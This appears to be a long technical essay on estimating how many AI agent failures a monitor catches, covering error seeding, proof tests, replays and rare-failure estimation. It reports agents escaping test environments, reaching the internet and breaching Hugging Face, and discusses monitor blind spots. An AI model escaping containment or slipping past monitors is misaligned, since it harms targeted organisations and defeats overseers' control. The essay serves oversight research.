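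These cases are better evidence about coverage than about how well the checks detect failures. Anthropic's usual monitoring flagged none of the six runs, but it did not cover them. The checks' recall across the whole evaluation programme was zero, while the recall of the monitoring itself remained untested. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, which may be right, but these runs cannot confirm it.

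The discoveries were also connected. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular informed the affected developers around the same time. Known incidents rose sharply partly because companies had started looking, so the rise is poor evidence that agents were failing more often than in the spring.

### Log reviews as a second check

A review of old logs can also miss failures. Anthropic went through more than 141,000 runs in two days, so it almost certainly relied on automated searches. It was looking for one kind of failure and could easily have overlooked an agent that did something harmful without reaching the internet. Anthropic later reported a fourth break-in, according to ETV Bharat. If that run was among those already reviewed, the review missed the break-in.

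OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for misaligned behaviour more broadly, Information Age reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported six more cases in mid-September and a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. In a post on evaluations by outside partners, OpenAI described incidents in which a misconfigured test environment had given its models internet access, and promised to review its own approach.

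Such a review could test a monitor's recall if the developer published how many of the failures it found occurred in monitored runs, and how many of those the monitor flagged at the time. A list of incidents alone gives neither number. OpenAI's internal reporting process could provide another test if staff recorded their findings before looking at the monitor's alarms. The overlap between the staff's findings and the alarms could then be used in the Lincoln-Petersen formula to estimate the total number of failures, though, as usual with this method, the estimate could miss failures that neither source can detect.

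The review also has to use different methods from the monitor. If the same language model reads the transcripts both times, it will probably miss the same lies, and the two lists will agree closely because they share the same omissions. Network logs, bank records and reports from outside the company are harder for an agent to influence through what it writes.

Any estimate for a recent period is provisional, because some failures have not yet been found. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, has compiled a list of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The true figure is probably longer, since the list cannot include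 incidents that have not yet been disclosed. A developer that estimated its September recall in early October would leave out many of the failures that its check was most likely to have missed. The Norwegian researchers, by contrast, allowed two years for a missed cancer to appear.

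## Planted failures and replayed incidents

An organisation can plant a failure rather than wait for someone to discover one. For example, it can insert a file deletion into the record of an ordinary run and see whether its check raises an alarm. Staff know where every planted failure is, so they can count the misses exactly. They can also plant as many as they like, even if real failures are rare.

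### Error seeding

Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed this method for finding errors in code in *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs* (1972). Programmers insert known errors into a program before testers examine it. If the testers find s of the S planted errors and n real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

N = nS / s

This is the formula that biologists use to count fish, with planted errors in place of marked fish.

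If the staff in the running example plant 50 failures and the check flags 40 of them, its estimated recall is 80%. The check also flagged 80 real failures, so the estimated total number of real failures is 80 × 50 / 40, or 100. The 95% interval for recall runs from 67% to 89%, which puts that total between about 90 and 119. The 20 failures that people found independently gave a wider interval for recall, from 56% to 94%. Staff can narrow the interval from planted failures by planting more.

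The staff need to list the planted failures separately so that they can remove them from the detection record. Otherwise the log would contain 120 true alarms, a third of them from planted failures. The staff also have to make these failures harmless, so they would edit a copy of a transcript rather than let an agent delete a customer's folder.

Mills's formula assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to find. People may plant errors that are too obvious, but they may also plant errors that are too hard to find. Andrews, Briand and Labiche compared real faults with two kinds of planted ones in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005). Small changes that a program made automatically were about as easy to detect as real faults, while faults that people had planted by hand seemed harder to detect. If the check in the running example flagged 80% of planted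 failures but only 40% of real ones, the formula would give an estimate of 100 real failures when there were 200.

### The rule of 59

If a check has recall r and its misses are independent, the probability that it flags all n planted failures is rⁿ. For a recall of 95% and 59 failures, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and it is smaller for any lower recall. If the check flags all 59, the organisation can therefore claim with 95% confidence that recall is above 95%. Using 58 failures is not quite enough, because the probability is then 5.1%.

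For any other target r, the organisation needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(r) planted failures. The next table also shows how many it needs if the check misses one.

| Recall to demonstrate | Planted failures needed with no misses | Planted failures needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The staff have to choose the column before the test. If they plan for 59 cases, see a miss and then add 34 more, they give a poor check two chances to pass.

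Planting failures takes far less work than an audit. To support the same claim by audit in the running example, staff would have to read about 450,000 silent runs and find no failures. The check's true recall is 80%, so its chance of flagging all 59 planted failures is about two in a million, and it would almost certainly fail the test.

However, the claim covers only failures like those planted. Suppose half of the organisation's real failures are deleted files and half are lies about results, and the check catches every deletion but no lies. It would flag all 59 planted deletions, but its recall on the organisation's real failures would be only 50%. The planted failures also have to differ from one another, because 59 copies of the same deletion amount to little more than one test.

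### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports plant fake threats during ordinary screening. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the software displays a message that it was fictional, and the screener checks the bag again for real ones. If the screener clears the bag, the software records a miss. Airports can therefore estimate what share of threats their screeners detect, even though real bombs almost never appear.

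The records can also show when detection gets worse. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016), Meuter and Lacherez used records from an international airport and found that screeners missed more of the projected threats when bags arrived quickly and the screeners had been at the screen for longer.

Planting threats makes them more common, which may improve the performance being measured, because people are more likely to miss rare objects. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues later found the same tendency in 125 newly trained US airport screeners.

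The people who review an automated check's alarms get bored. If staff planted 100 failures in the running example, the check would flag about 80 of them, and the share of true alarms in the reviewers' queue would rise from 7% to 14%. The reviewers might then work more carefully than usual. Airports avoid this problem by projecting fake threats all the time, so that test conditions match ordinary working conditions.

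A projected image tests only whether the screener can read the screen. In 2015 undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints, and ABC News reported that they succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts also tested the scanners and the searches of passengers. Like a projected image, a failure that staff insert into a finished transcript tests whether the check recognises it, but not whether the logging system would have recorded it. To test both, staff can have a live agent commit a harmless failure in a closed environment.

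### Proof tests

A check may also stop working altogether, for instance because a software update changes the format of its input. It then raises no alarms, and if alarms are normally rare, nobody may notice for months. Reliability engineers look for such hidden faults with proof tests, such as releasing test gas next to a gas detector to see whether the alarm sounds.

Suppose a check breaks at a constant average rate of λ times per year, and staff test it every T years and repair any fault at once. At time t after a test, the chance that the check still works is e^(−λt). Its average over the whole interval is (1 − e^(−λT)) / λT, so the share of time that the check is dead is

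1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λT

A check that breaks once every two years on average has a λ of 0.5 per year. It is broken about 21% of the time with yearly tests and about 2% of the time with monthly tests, where T is 1/12. When tests are frequent, the share of time it is broken is close to λT/2, because a fault goes unnoticed for half an interval on average.

If the check in the running example broke this often and staff tested it yearly, it would catch about 63 of every 100 failures instead of 80. With monthly tests it would catch about 78. At this rate of breakdown, each week that a repair takes also adds about one percentage point to the dead time.

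Many tests exercise only part of the check. Suppose a monthly test finds 80% of faults, and the rest remain until a full inspection every five years. These remaining faults occur 0.1 times a year, so λT is again 0.5 and they alone leave the check dead 21% of the time. Including the faults that the monthly test finds raises this to about 23%. Running the partial test every week would reduce the total only to about 22%, because it would still miss the same faults.

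A test message to the on-call engineer's phone shows that pages arrive, but not that the check receives the agents' tool calls. The automatic stop that failed at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 would need a separate test, in which staff let it shut down a real but unimportant job.

### A monitor for simulated driving

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor for self-driving vehicles by creating difficult conditions and waiting for failures. They ran a neural network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. The safety rule required that an object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. They wrote the rule in a formal language and generated the monitor from it automatically. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the network.

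The researchers ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed in 31 of the difficult scenarios without giving any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one of the failures, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the network lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor detected that a pedestrian it had been tracking nearby had disappeared.

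In both misses, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects that the network classified as pedestrians, so the monitor had nothing to check. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the network must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. But a monitor can enforce that rule only if it has data on which objects are real pedestrians. The simulator has this data, but a car on the road would need another source, such as a second sensor.

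With 31 failures, the 95% interval for recall runs from 79% to 98%. The failures were also the kind that best suits the monitor, because Yang and Wang defined a failure as a breach of the safety rule that the monitor enforces. The experiment did not test the monitor on dangers outside that rule, such as a network that misjudges a pedestrian's speed.

The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios. Yang and Wang calculate that its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which would mean about 36,000 false alarms in the running example. They don't report the number of false alarms in the 69 difficult scenarios in which the network did not fail, although false alarms seem most likely in rain and glare.

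### The checks of self-improving agents

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which tested checks that AI agents had written for their own programs. The agents wrote and improved programs for five tasks, and each finished program then ran without the agent. Some programs contained checks to detect when the program's assumptions no longer held. An alarm would call the agent back to repair the program.

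The researchers then changed the environment. In the arcade game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, one change made the divers swim away from the submarine. AI sessions that had not seen the programs wrote all but nine of the changes. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half of its original score over ten episodes. A check missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of those episodes.

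The next table compares the checks in programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a general monitor that the researchers built. The monitor learns from 20 normal episodes how much each recorded quantity varies and raises an alarm when a quantity leaves its usual range. The last column counts only programs that kept working despite a change.

| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the general monitor | Working programs flagged by the general monitor |
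|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 22 | 55% | 18% | 58% |
| Managing a simulated web service | 25 | 64% | 0% | 52% |
| Daily reports from several apps | 28 | 89% | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax, a survival game | 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A correct check can miss a failure if the situation it tests never arises. One program checked whether the number of divers on board rose whenever the submarine reached a diver. After a change made the divers flee, the submarine never reached one, so the check never returned a result. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero without triggering an alarm.

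The Codex agents wrote better checks when they were told why the checks mattered. Cao and colleagues told new Codex agents that only an alarm from their checks could call them back. The share of failures that the checks missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest, mainly because the agents added checks that rescues were still happening, and from 95% to 0% in the reporting task. Three other models given the same instruction still missed between 84% and 100% of failures in the reporting task.

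These percentages are less certain than the number of failures suggests, because one change often broke many programs. Across all 40 Seaquest programs, five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures. When Cao and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% interval for the 52% in the table ran from 32% to 71%.

The general monitor also had a history of poor results. Before each round of tests in Seaquest, the researchers wrote down the result they expected. They aimed for the monitor to miss no more than 10% of failures.

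| Round | Version of the monitor | Failures | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 50 | 21 (42%) |
| 2 | Revised | 64 | 13 (20%) |
| 3 | Revised again | 11 | Too few failures for a verdict |
| 4 to 7 | Final | 295 | 9 (3%) |

Cao and colleagues had decided in advance that a verdict required at least 20 failures. Eleven failures would have been weak evidence, because even catching all of them would have supported only a recall above 76%. Using new changes in each round also mattered, because testing the revised monitor on the original 50 failures would mainly have shown whether the researchers had fixed the misses they already knew about.

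### Known and new kinds of failure

A check can have high recall on the kinds of failure its builders studied and much lower recall on others. The general monitor missed 3% of failures in Seaquest, the game the researchers had developed it for, but 61% in the reporting task. The changes in that task affected details the monitor did not record, such as the format of a date or an email address.

Cao and colleagues measured the difference more directly by asking each Codex agent to write a monitor for its finished program. Some agents first saw up to three recordings of their program failing. The next table separates failures under the changes shown in those recordings from failures under changes no agent had seen.

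| Monitor | Missed under changes in the recordings | Missed under new changes |
|---|---|---|
| Written without examples | 18% | 28% |
| Written with examples | 4% | 19% |

With examples, recall was 96% for known kinds of failure and 81% for new ones. Part of this gap arose because the new kinds were harder to detect, as the first row shows. The examples raised recall by 14 percentage points for known kinds and nine for new ones. However, three of the sessions with examples broke down, and the researchers reran them. When they followed their original plan and counted those sessions as never raising an alarm, the gain for new kinds shrank to four points and might have been due to chance.

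An organisation should therefore report the two recalls separately, because nobody knows in advance what proportion of failures will be of new kinds. With recalls of 96% for known kinds and 81% for new ones, overall recall would be about 92% if a quarter of next year's failures were new, and about 85% if three-quarters were.

Engineers can estimate recall on new kinds of failure by building the check without one known kind, testing it on that kind, and repeating this for each known kind. The sample size is then the number of kinds rather than the number of failures. Applying the rule of 59 to new kinds would take 59 different kinds that the engineers had not used to build the check, and few organisations have that many.

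Random sampling gives a check some protection against kinds of failure that nobody thought of. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether the first layer of its monitoring detects unknown forms of misalignment, so the company also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the first does not flag. If the first layer missed 20 failures, about one would still reach the second.

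### OpenAI's replays of the Hugging Face incident

Engineers can also run a check on the record of a past incident. This replay is more realistic than most planted failures because the failure and the ordinary activity around it are both real. But a replay usually covers a single incident, and the engineers know what they are looking for.

OpenAI's August technical report states that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* summarises the details OpenAI added in late October. OpenAI had replayed the recorded activity, and the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging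 Face's systems.

The claim is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But the timing depends on which events OpenAI counted as the escape and the breach. According to the technical report, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert 30 minutes after that escape would have come about 76 hours before that first extraction. OpenAI may have counted from a later escape, on the night of 9 July, when an agent took control of the machine hosting its test environment and then got past the network controls. It may also have counted the breach from the first command that agents ran on a Hugging Face server, more than 11 hours after they extracted the secrets. A replay result is easier to judge if the developer gives the exact time of each event and alert.

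OpenAI's second claim is that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested in preliminary experiments. Auto-review is a feature of Codex in which another model examines risky actions before the agent carries them out. About 700 agents took part in the attack, but the technical report does not give the number of runs tested or how OpenAI chose them.

A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after auto-review blocked them. They would have tried something else, as they did after OpenAI closed their earlier route to the internet, and the rest of the recording would no longer apply. So the share of recorded actions that auto-review flags is a poor estimate of the share of attacks it would stop. OpenAI could learn more by rerunning the same agents in a closed copy of the environment with auto-review switched on.

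### Hindsight and false alarms

OpenAI changed its monitoring between the incident and the replay. In August, it announced that it was investing significantly more computing power in monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI also acknowledges in the technical report that hindsight had helped it improve its recall of the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. That remark concerns its searches of old training and evaluation runs, so it does not prove that engineers tuned the live monitors to this incident. But OpenAI has not shown that they didn't, so the replay is best treated as evidence of recall on a known kind of failure.

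The company could separate the effects by replaying the incident with the monitors exactly as they were on 1 July. If the old version also raised the alarm, the only problem was that nobody had switched it on for these evaluations. If only the new version did, the next test should use incidents that did not inform the changes, such as some that OpenAI later found in its old logs.

The escape of 20 September is better evidence in this respect, because the monitors detected it live and the agent used a different route to the internet. But it is only one success, which by the formula behind the rule of 59 supports only a recall above 5%. It also became public because the monitors caught it, and an escape they missed might still be unknown.

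OpenAI did not publish the number of false alarms with either claim. Without that number, a successful replay is weak evidence that a monitor works, since a monitor that flagged everything would also have flagged the break-in. In an extreme case, Cao and colleagues told agents to write monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number. Those monitors missed none of the 295 failures in Seaquest, but they raised an alarm in 99.8% of normal episodes.

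False alarms are a particular concern here because the agents were assigned to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, so an honest attempt looks much like an attack. OpenAI also reports that the classifiers on its public products would have flagged the models' output in these evaluations as unsafe. That is weak evidence that the classifiers could detect the break-in, because they would presumably flag honest attempts too. OpenAI runs the evaluations without the classifiers to measure what the models can do.

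A fair replay would include every evaluation from the same weeks, with and without misbehaviour, and count how often the monitors would have paged staff in each. Two pages in June and July, both about the escaping agents, would be an impressive result, but if there had been 200, staff might have given the alert before the breach no more attention than the others.

Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues does not provide one, because OpenAI's safeguards were outside its scope.

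### Whether staff would have acted

An alert 30 hours before the breach would have left enough time to stop the run, since OpenAI began stopping runs within hours of the alerts of 19 July and 20 September. But staff decided to act on those alerts. Axios reported that after the correct alert of 27 June, they let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is meant to prevent such decisions, but the replay ended when the system sent the alert, so it did not test the rule. The outcome would also have depended on how much the staff paused, since stopping one run would have left the other agents working.

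Cao and colleagues could include the response in their own replays because they had recorded what the agents achieved when called back. They simulated ten-day periods in which the environment changed before the fourth day and broke the program. In Seaquest, programs kept 35% of their normal performance over the ten days if nobody called the agent. They kept 46% when their own checks called it, 81% when the general monitor did, and 86% if the call came on the day of the change. Perfect repairs after every call from the programs' own checks would have added only one percentage point, because those calls came too late, too early or not at all.

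An organisation needs drills to test human responders. OpenAI could feed the records of a past escape into its live monitoring early on a Sunday morning, without warning the on-call staff, and measure how long they take to pause the affected run. It should reveal the drill only once they have paused the run or dismissed the alert. Some drills should be as ambiguous as the alert of 27 June. Each drill interrupts real work, and at one a month an organisation would need almost five years to run 59. Drills are therefore better at exposing a broken step than at proving that the response is reliable.

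## Estimated failure rates for very rare failures

An organisation can also estimate how often its system fails without using the check. If it estimates 100 failures in a million runs and staff have confirmed 80 of the check's alarms from those runs, the check's recall is probably around 80%. However, counting rare failures takes a lot of work.

### The cost of counting rare failures

The direct method is to run the system many times, label each run as a failure or not, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. With n runs and a base rate of π, the relative standard error of this estimate is about 1/√(nπ). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. Staff would have to label a million runs at the base rate of the running example, and ten million at a base rate of one in 100,000.

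A small test usually finds no rare failures, which can be misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several small language models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but responded harmfully at least once to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

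*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for models with nearly perfect test scores. A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails 100 times as often as one that is right 99.999% of the time. But the less reliable model still has about a 37% chance of answering 1,000 questions without an error, so a test of that size may not distinguish the two.

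### Importance sampling

Importance sampling avoids much of this work. The analyst runs an altered version of the model that fails often, then scales down the weight of each failure according to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. These likelihoods can be calculated because a language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The analyst can do this for each failing answer that appears, although there are far too many possible failing answers to add up all their probabilities.

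Suppose a model can fail by giving answer A or answer B, and the analyst runs the altered version 1,000 times.

| Failing answer | Probability in the original | Probability in the altered version | Weight | Times seen | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00008 | 0.16 | 0.0005 | 160 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 100 | 0.02 |

The weight is the first probability divided by the second. The weighted totals add up to 0.10, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000, which is correct. A thousand runs of the original model would have had a 90% chance of containing no failure at all. In general, the estimate is

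(1/n) Σ F(y) p(y) / q(y)

where F(y) is 1 if answer y is a failure and 0 otherwise, p is the probability in the original model, q the probability in the altered one, and the sum runs over the n sampled answers.

The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original also gives a third failing answer, C, once in 10,000 runs, but the altered version gives it only once in 100,000. The true failure rate is then two in 10,000. A thousand altered runs will almost certainly not contain C, so the estimate will stay at one in 10,000. If C does appear once, its weight of 10 will raise the estimate to about 1%, which is 50 times too high. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that the estimate will probably be zero if nobody can find an example of the failure.

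Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adding a vector to the model's internal activity that pushed it towards harmful answers. Their estimates matched direct counts but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Developers often train a model further to suppress a failure, which is called safety fine-tuning. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reverse the effect of that training to make the failure common again. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, a language model they fine-tuned to write code that compares two secret tokens (passwords or similar codes). The safe code takes the same time whatever the tokens contain. The failure is a plain equality test, whose running time can reveal something about the secret. The original and fine-tuned models typically produced no failures in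 2,000 runs each, so these runs could not show whether the fine-tuning had helped.

The first step is to amplify the failure. At each point in the text, the method compares the next-token probabilities of the original model, p_M, with those of the fine-tuned one, p_N. It then samples from a new distribution:

log p_α = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) − log Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to −1 gives the fine-tuned one. Positive values change the probabilities in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the one that leads to failure has a probability of 1% in the original model and 0.1% in the fine-tuned one. Its probability rises to about 9% when α is 1 and about 51% when α is 2.

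The second step is to choose α. It must be high enough that failures are no longer rare, but not so high that nearly every run fails, because the failure rate then stops following the steady trend that the last step needs. To find such a value without labelling anything, the researchers used the KL divergence to measure how far the amplified model's output had moved from the original's. If amplification changed only how often the model failed, this divergence would level off at −ln q, where q is the original failure rate. In practice the output changes in other ways too, so they used the divergence only to choose α. In the secret-token test, they chose 4.5.

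The last step is to label one batch of 1,024 runs at that setting and estimate the original rates. In the secret-token test, 124 of the runs failed. The method makes two estimates from the same batch. One is importance sampling, as described above. The other, which the researchers treat as the main result, extrapolates the failure rate P* at the chosen setting α* down to another setting β:

P(β) = P* e^((β − α*)s)

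Here s is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate as α changes. The token probabilities give the rate at which each failing answer becomes more likely as α rises, and averaging these rates over the sampled failures estimates s. If s were 1.6, an invented value, the failure rate would fall from 12% at α = 4.5 to about one in 55,000 at α = −1, the setting for the fine-tuned model.

This extrapolation assumes that the slope stays the same all the way down. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) made a similar assumption in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, where they fitted a line to failure rates at several labelled settings. Reichherzer and colleagues fitted such a line to four hand-picked settings in the secret-token test. For both models, its estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts and required about 87 times fewer runs. They admit that this result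 was partly luck.

### Accuracy on 41 targets

Reichherzer and colleagues then estimated 41 failure rates, 29 for short code expressions and 12 for complete functions. Thirty-seven of the extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly. When the researchers labelled 1,024 runs per target without amplification, they found no failures for 30 of 49 short-expression targets.

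The budget of about 1,000 labelled runs excludes the unlabelled runs used to choose α, which made up about 70% of all runs for short expressions. Leaving these runs unlabelled saves labelling time, but they still use computing power.

The two kinds of estimate were inaccurate in different cases. The next table shows five of the 12 results for complete functions. Each estimate is divided by the direct measurement, so 1 means they match exactly. The last column gives the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures.

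| Failure | Direct rate per 10,000 runs | Extrapolation | Importance sampling | Also seen under amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption starting value, later version | 1.2 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| Loading a data file, version 8 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| Loading a data file, version 9 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Encryption starting value, earlier version | 39 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| Encryption key size | 0.9 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 94% |

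Importance sampling failed badly when the amplified model rarely wrote the programs that mattered, like answer C in the example. It did better than extrapolation when the model wrote nearly all of those programs. But an analyst can calculate the last column only after making the direct count that the method is supposed to replace.

The success rate of 37 out of 41 has a 95% interval from 77% to 96%, and the real uncertainty is larger because many targets shared a task or a fine-tuned model. Each target had at least five directly counted failures, so the accuracy for rarer failures is unknown. In one further case, the method gave no estimate because of a rule that withholds estimates when too many amplified runs fail. The researchers added this rule after collecting the direct counts for that case. Without it, the estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high.

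### Forecasts from the worst test cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that needs no second model. It uses the riskiest requests in a test to forecast how risky the worst request will be among a larger number of future requests. The researchers first measure the probability p that each test request produces the failure, even when p is tiny, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fit this line to the top ten scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

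Suppose one request in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. These scores correspond to failure probabilities of about 0.06% and 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in requests adds 0.5 to the score, so the worst of 10,000 requests should score about −1.0, a forecast failure probability of 6.6%, and the worst of 100,000 should score about −0.5, a forecast of 19%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. This is a looser standard than the factor of three used for ALE, but ALE estimates how often a model fails on a given prompt, while this forecast predicts how dangerous the worst prompt will be.

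The forecast can be far too low if a rare kind of request is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting an offensive first word as a failure. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models. In another experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

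### Comparing expected failures with confirmed detections

Suppose an independent estimate for the running example is 100 failures in a million runs, and the organisation assumes it could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The true number is then between 33 and 300, and the 80 confirmed detections raise the lower limit to 80. Recall is lowest if there were 300 failures, so it is at least 80 out of 300, or about 27%. By comparison, a random audit of 3,000 silent runs that found no failures allowed a recall as low as 7%.

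The same estimate can also set an upper limit on recall, which the alarm log could never do.

| Confirmed detections | Lowest recall | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 7% | 61% |
| 5 | 2% | 15% |

The check raised five confirmed alarms against an estimated 33 to 300 failures, so it probably missed most of the failures. A manager who looked only at the alarms might conclude instead that the agents rarely fail.

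These limits depend on the factor of three, which is not guaranteed. In the third row of the table of complete functions, the extrapolated rate was only 12% of the direct rate. If the estimate of 100 failures were too low by the same factor, there would be about 830 failures, and the check's recall would be about 10%.

### Limits on using the estimate

The analyst has to specify the failure in advance, and the specification may not capture what matters. For the two data-file results in the table, the researchers counted programs that worked but failed a security test. In all the failures they counted directly, the program had loaded the file by the safe method and only failed to catch an error. Such an estimate is comparable only with alarms about the same kind of failure.

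Labelling mistakes can also distort the estimate. If a reviewer wrongly labels a harmless answer as a failure, importance sampling gives it a weight of about one or more, since the original model is usually at least as likely to write it. One such mistake in 1,000 runs would add about 0.1% to the estimate, which is ten times the true rate in the running example. Reichherzer and colleagues avoided most such mistakes with automatic code tests, but no comparable test exists for whether an agent has lied.

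ALE also requires the token probabilities of both versions of the model, which outsiders usually can't get for a commercial system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that samples only the original model and periodically shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure. Like ALE, it has to identify the path to the failure. In an example from a comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post, a model insults users with one word once in a million runs and with another once in 100,000. If the less safe version uses only the first word, extrapolation will miss the second and give a rate 11 times too low.

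A failure rate that is accurate for test prompts may be wrong for real use. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests 25 times each without trying to trick the model. Rewording one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to as much as 19%. The evidence for ALE comes from fixed prompts and short pieces of code, whereas an agent may write thousands of tokens and react to what it finds. To estimate a base rate for the running example, the organisation would need prompts that reflect its agents' actual work.

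Test prompts can also be narrow or easy for a model to recognise as tests, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. OpenAI has tried to avoid this by replaying past conversations with a new model before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of challenging prompts. However, predicting the direction of a change is easier than estimating a rate, and replaying conversations is still direct sampling, so it needs just as many samples when failures are rare.

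## What a history without alarms can show, in theory

Suppose a check reads a million agent runs and flags none of them. The organisation has no alarms to confirm and no detections to compare with an estimated failure rate. The history is still some evidence that the agents rarely fail, because agents that failed often would probably have set off an alarm by now. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs, the check's recall and whether the check was working.

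### The rule of three

Imagine first that people would notice every failure. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that N runs all go well is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/N.

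Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this rule to doctors' attention in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. With ten, the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%.

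*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that starts putting low-risk heart patients in beds without heart monitors. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is clearly low, but by the rule of three it could be as high as 3%.

The 95% means that if the true risk were above 3%, a record this good would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 3%, because that probability also depends on what the doctors knew beforehand. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

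N has to be the number of independent cases. Suppose that the million runs consist of 1,000 tasks that agents repeated 1,000 times each, and that an agent either always fails at a task or never does. The organisation then has only 1,000 independent cases, so up to 0.3% of similar tasks could lead to failure.

### Adding the check's recall

An organisation that relies on a check sees only the failures that the check flags, which occur at a rate of πr, the base rate times the recall. A history without alarms therefore limits πr, rather than π, to 3/N. Dividing by the recall gives

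π ≤ 3 / (Nr)

The next table applies this to a million runs without an alarm.

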